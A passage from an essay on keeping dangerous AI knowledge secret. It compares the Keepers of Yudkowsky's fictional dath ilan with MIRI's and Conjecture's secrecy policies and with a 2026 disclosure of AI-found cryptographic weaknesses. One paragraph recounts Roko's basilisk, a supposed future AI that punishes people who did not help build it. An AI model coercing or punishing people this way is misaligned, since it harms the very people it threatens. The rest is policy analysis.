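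Real Keepers could answer that complaint by releasing old secrets that had become safe, so that the public could judge whether they had been worth keeping. If the Keepers chose which secrets to release, they would naturally choose flattering ones. Outsiders would need to make the selection, perhaps by lot, from a list that somebody the outsiders trusted had checked for completeness. Even then, Keepers who had been honest about a hundred small secrets might have been dishonest about the largest one.

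At the end of Brennan's story, Vellam becomes a Keeper. Recruiting people like him gives the order some stubborn critics, but it also takes them away from the public they might have warned. In Yudkowsky's own version, a fifth of the smart people work on the secret project. Their number may protect against corruption better than the festival does, because a few plotters would have to deceive or win over many able colleagues who know about AGI. But if those colleagues discovered that the Keepers had become corrupt, they would have to get the news past the same maximum security that keeps AGI secret.

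## What carries over to the real world

The Keepers stay honest in Yudkowsky's texts because he wrote them that way, and a real order with the same rules might not. Kwa, who compiled the passages on AI, still takes the setting seriously. In most of his fiction, Yudkowsky tries to work out what would really follow from a premise, so Kwa reads dath ilan as Yudkowsky's forecast for a world where Yudkowsky is the median person. Kwa guesses that about 30 percent of the compiled material is irrelevant worldbuilding and that Yudkowsky wrote the rest to show what good coordination could do.

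Several readers disagreed. One said that an idea from fiction may be worth considering, but that its success in the story adds almost nothing to the case for it. Another recalled a joke about Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, whose plan for the perfect revolution starts with living on the moon and finding a sentient computer. A third cited Yudkowsky's 2007 essay warning against generalizing from fictional evidence, in which he argues that even careful science fiction isn't a forecast, because a storyteller has to pick one course of events where an analyst would spread probability over many. By the end of the discussion, Kwa thought the compilation was less useful than before.

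A story can still show what an institution would need in order to work. Yudkowsky gave the Keepers worldwide limits on computers, a trained public and a reputation for honesty that nobody seriously doubts. He likes the Keepers and could invent whatever he wanted, so the fact that he gave them this many advantages is weak evidence that hiding AGI is hard.

### Intelligence or coordination

Whether Earth could copy the Keepers depends on which of dath ilan's advantages matters most. Kwa strongly suspects it is coordination. The obvious alternative is the population's average IQ of 143.

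Roughly one in 500 of Earth's eight billion or so people reaches that score, which is about 16 million people. That is eight times the low estimate of two million staff for the secret project. Earth has enough clever people, but they work for rival companies and governments. One reader similarly argued that reckless AI development pays better than careful development, and that more intelligence wouldn't change that.

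The comparison is very different at the highest IQs. Another reader noted that if the average is 143, people three standard deviations above it have an IQ of 188. A bell curve puts about 1.3 million people at or above that level in dath ilan and fewer than twenty on Earth. No test measures IQ that high, so these figures only illustrate how much a higher average multiplies the number of exceptional people. Kwa is probably wrong if alignment depends on a few insights that only people this intelligent could have, but coordination matters more if alignment mainly needs decades of careful work by many able people.

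Intelligence might also produce coordination, though readers of the 2021 exchange disagreed. One argued that cleverer people would do more of what their jobs reward, so drug regulators would catch more errors, drug companies would hide errors better, and patients would be no better off. Another replied that many bad policies survive only because the public misunderstands them. That seems right for policies that voters can repeal, but a race between AI companies can continue even when everyone understands it, because each company loses by stopping alone. A better-informed public would help mainly by supporting an agreement that binds all the companies.

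The two advantages also share a history in dath ilan. Its government pays smart and altruistic people to have more children, so a collective policy helped produce the population's intelligence. Yudkowsky is the median person there, so dath ilani share many of his assumptions as well as his ability. People who already think alike need less persuading, and Earth could not get that advantage by setting up an order of Keepers.

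Yudkowsky's answers in the 2021 exchange do little to separate these causes. One reader complained that he kept describing good outcomes without saying how dath ilan reached them, which the reader found close to showing off. In his answers, a problem never arose because dath ilani were good at economics, or everyone would have noticed it and fixed it. Another reader replied that results are easier to describe than the system that produces them, and that some of Earth's clumsy institutions survive because they are hard to abuse. If expert detectives replaced juries because they sound like better judges of guilt, for example, they could grow confident in weak evidence and send innocent people to prison, since detectives seldom find out which of their conclusions were wrong.

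Planecrash describes one formal power that the Keepers have over Governance. The head of the military reports to the Chief Executive and also to a Keeper under oath. If the Chief Executive or the Legislature tries to fire or demote the head of the military, or to cut their pay, the Keeper can block it. A commander who refused an order to crush all resistance could therefore keep the job. Earth could copy this rule, and many judges already have similar protection against dismissal. But the rule depends on a Keeper who will stand by a promise under any political pressure, and a real government would have to find such a person and know that it had found one.

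### Why Yudkowsky speaks out on Earth

Yudkowsky's conduct is nearly the opposite of the Keepers'. He has publicly warned about AGI for more than twenty years, and his 2025 book with Soares calls for an international halt to developing superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky once tried something closer to the Keepers' methods. In 2010, a LessWrong user suggested that a future AI might punish people who had foreseen it but had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea, which became known as Roko's basilisk. The ban lasted about five years and made the idea famous. He controlled only one forum, so his readers could still discuss the idea elsewhere.

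Yudkowsky has given two reasons for speaking publicly about AGI, the first through a fictional narrator. The narrator of the 2014 "confession" complains that Earth was slow to support his work on AI. Before any support developed, he had to "quixotically" start Earth down the 200-year road to the shadarak, the forerunners of the Keepers. He had no Keepers to report to, so he had to create an audience that could understand the problem. Yudkowsky gave the second reason in his own voice, in a March 2023 article for *Time*. He had spent two decades trying to get the AI industry to take the danger seriously. Friends then told him that when people outside the industry first heard of the risk of extinction, they tended to answer that perhaps nobody should build AGI. He found this saner than what he had heard from the industry, and it gave him a little hope.

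Both passages explain why silence would be a poor strategy on Earth, though neither discusses whether Earth should have Keepers. The Keepers could hide AGI because hardly anyone had thought of it, whereas large companies on Earth openly say it is their goal. If the people who fear AGI stopped talking, the public would hear only from those who want to build it.

Yudkowsky still favors keeping some knowledge from spreading. He and Soares argue in their book that governments should outlaw publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. He wants everyone to know about the danger and as few people as possible to know how to create it, whereas the Keepers hide both.

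### Secrecy at MIRI and Conjecture

Two organizations have tried to keep alignment research secret for reasons similar to the Keepers'. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, announced that it would keep most new results private unless its researchers decided they were worth publishing. MIRI worried that its ideas might help people build more capable AI. It also wanted its staff to be able to think without asking at every step whether an idea was safe to share.

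Two years later MIRI reported that the main research it had kept private had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to focus on it. By early 2024 it had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Secrecy made the failure less useful, because outsiders could not learn which approaches had gone wrong. It may not have caused the failure, since open research hasn't solved alignment either. Donors were also in something like the position of the Representatives, paying for work whose details they could not examine.

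Conjecture, an AI company in London, set out more detailed rules in its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), which covers information that could speed up AGI. The policy sorts projects into three levels. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, members of named groups may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. The policy protects obvious things, such as code that trains AI systems faster. It also forbids staff to reveal that Conjecture is interested in using a published technique to speed up training, because that alone would draw attention to the technique. The Keepers likewise draw attention to a topic when they bet against it.

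Conjecture explained the limits on access with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of keeping all the secrets, the chance that all 30 keep them is 74 percent. If each has a 95 percent chance, it falls to 21 percent. Dath ilan's project has at least two million people. For an even chance that none of them ever talks, each person's chance of talking could be no more than about one in three million. The calculation assumes that people leak independently and that any leak is fatal, so it overstates the risk for a society where listeners would report a leak or keep quiet.

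Conjecture's rules contain checks that Yudkowsky's texts don't mention for the Keepers. A private project can be published only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Yudkowsky was among those being considered as trusted outsiders. Each secret project must have a document listing who knows about it. Conjecture accepted the small security risk of keeping these lists because people need to know whom they can talk to. Staff who are asked directly about a secret should admit that they are following a secrecy policy and explain why.

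A lot still depended on Connor Leahy, the chief executive. He had access to every secret and private project, and could decide alone whether someone had leaked on purpose. Deliberate leaks meant dismissal. If he was the suspect, a named colleague would judge the case. This is reasonable in a small company, where people can watch their chief executive closely enough, but a worldwide order with the same rule would need much stronger outside review.

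The policy also addresses loneliness, a problem that hardly appears in dath ilan. Many of Conjecture's staff were young immigrants who socialized mostly with one another and talked mostly about their work. Conjecture expected secrecy to isolate them, and lonely or frightened people to leak more. It considered assigning at least two people to any secret project and giving them a trusted confidant who would know only the project's general nature. Dath ilan's recruits surely have it harder, because they have to pretend to the world that they have burned out or retired.

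Outsiders can't easily judge how well the policy worked, because success would leave no visible evidence. Leahy has since become a prominent campaigner against the race to AGI. He and MIRI now both try to persuade the public and governments, which an internal secrecy policy cannot do.

### Secrecy between opponents

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in 2021 that "infohazard" is mainly a concept about conflict. Her claim fits a standard result in decision theory that a perfectly rational person acting alone never expects to lose by receiving free information, since they could ignore it. Information becomes dangerous mostly when other people can use it against you. Anyone who calls a fact an infohazard is therefore usually taking a side, and it makes sense to ask whom they want to keep from knowing it.

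If this is right, the Keepers are an odd case, because dath ilan has less conflict than almost any imaginable society yet keeps the largest secret.

The best reply is that people who want the same things can still make different mistakes. Suppose ten laboratories all want to avoid a catastrophe, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous machine is safe. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 65 percent. Keeping the dangerous knowledge from nine of them would cut it to 10 percent, which is enough to explain secrecy in a peaceful world. Taylor's question still matters because somebody has to choose which laboratory gets the knowledge, and the people who choose may well prefer their own.

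Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, raised that worry in April 2025, arguing that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. A small group inside one company would have to judge whether the AGI was under control, without help from most of the world's experts. If it was under control, the same few people would hold enormous power before anyone outside knew there was something to object to.

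Companies can answer that openness helps rivals catch up and shows thieves what is worth stealing. This is a good argument for protecting the trained model and the methods used to build it, but a much weaker one for hiding that the model exists. In 2024 Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that companies disclose new capabilities, the goals they train their models to follow, and their reasons for thinking the models safe. Some of that would still encourage competitors, but a company could disclose all of it without giving anyone the means to build the same system, and outsiders would at least know when to ask questions.

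### A secret about encryption

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a danger while withholding its details. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

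Like the Keepers, the companies know something dangerous and ask the public to act without seeing the evidence, though their statement doesn't mention dath ilan. The main difference is that the companies had to announce the danger, because the defense requires a huge number of organizations to replace their software, and nobody can organize that in secret. An ordinary dath ilani has no comparable way to protect themselves against AGI, so the Keepers lose less by keeping quiet.

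One drawback of the announcement is that hostile codebreakers learn there is something to find. Withholding the methods makes their search harder, and the secret becomes less valuable as organizations replace the weak systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, so their secret may need to last only a few years. But anyone who has stored old encrypted messages might still be able to read them after the move.

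Other forms of control soon followed. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and spies on foreign ones, was considering whether to require security clearances and the right to see findings first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The agency's two jobs give it a conflict of interest, because a weakness that endangers Americans may also help it read other countries' messages.

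An older case shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such an agency. In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher, the Data Encryption Standard, in consultation with the NSA, and would not explain how it had chosen some of the cipher's tables. Critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 academics published a powerful new method of attack, and the tables resisted it unusually well. An IBM designer later confirmed that his team had already known of the attack and had kept it secret at the NSA's request. Outsiders had to wait about fifteen years to learn that the experts had deserved their trust on the tables. But critics had also complained that the cipher's key was too short, which they could check for themselves, and they were right. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in less than three days.

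*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She argues that people can trust modern ciphers largely because outsiders have spent decades openly trying to break them. She also doubts that anyone can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories. If researchers on one side stop looking for weaknesses, they may learn of the next one later than their opponents do.

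Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is more willing to accept a pause. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026), he says he thinks a pause could gain between a few months and a year or two, which may be worth it if the consequences of a cryptographic break are bad enough. He rejects the claim that governments can't restrict mathematics, and quotes Yudkowsky's co-author Soares as saying, "So it turns out that we can regulate math."

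But Mowshowitz accepts much of Goldwasser's worry. During a pause, defenders don't find out which systems will break, so they have less evidence to show organizations that are slow to upgrade. AI models also keep improving in general, so whoever resumes the work could break many things quickly. One commentator he quotes expects openly available Chinese models to make the same discoveries six to nine months later, though Mowshowitz guesses closer to twelve. He sees the same difficulties, on a larger scale, in any attempt to slow AI as a whole. The Keepers largely avoid them because their controls cover the whole world, whereas the US government has asked three American companies to stop.
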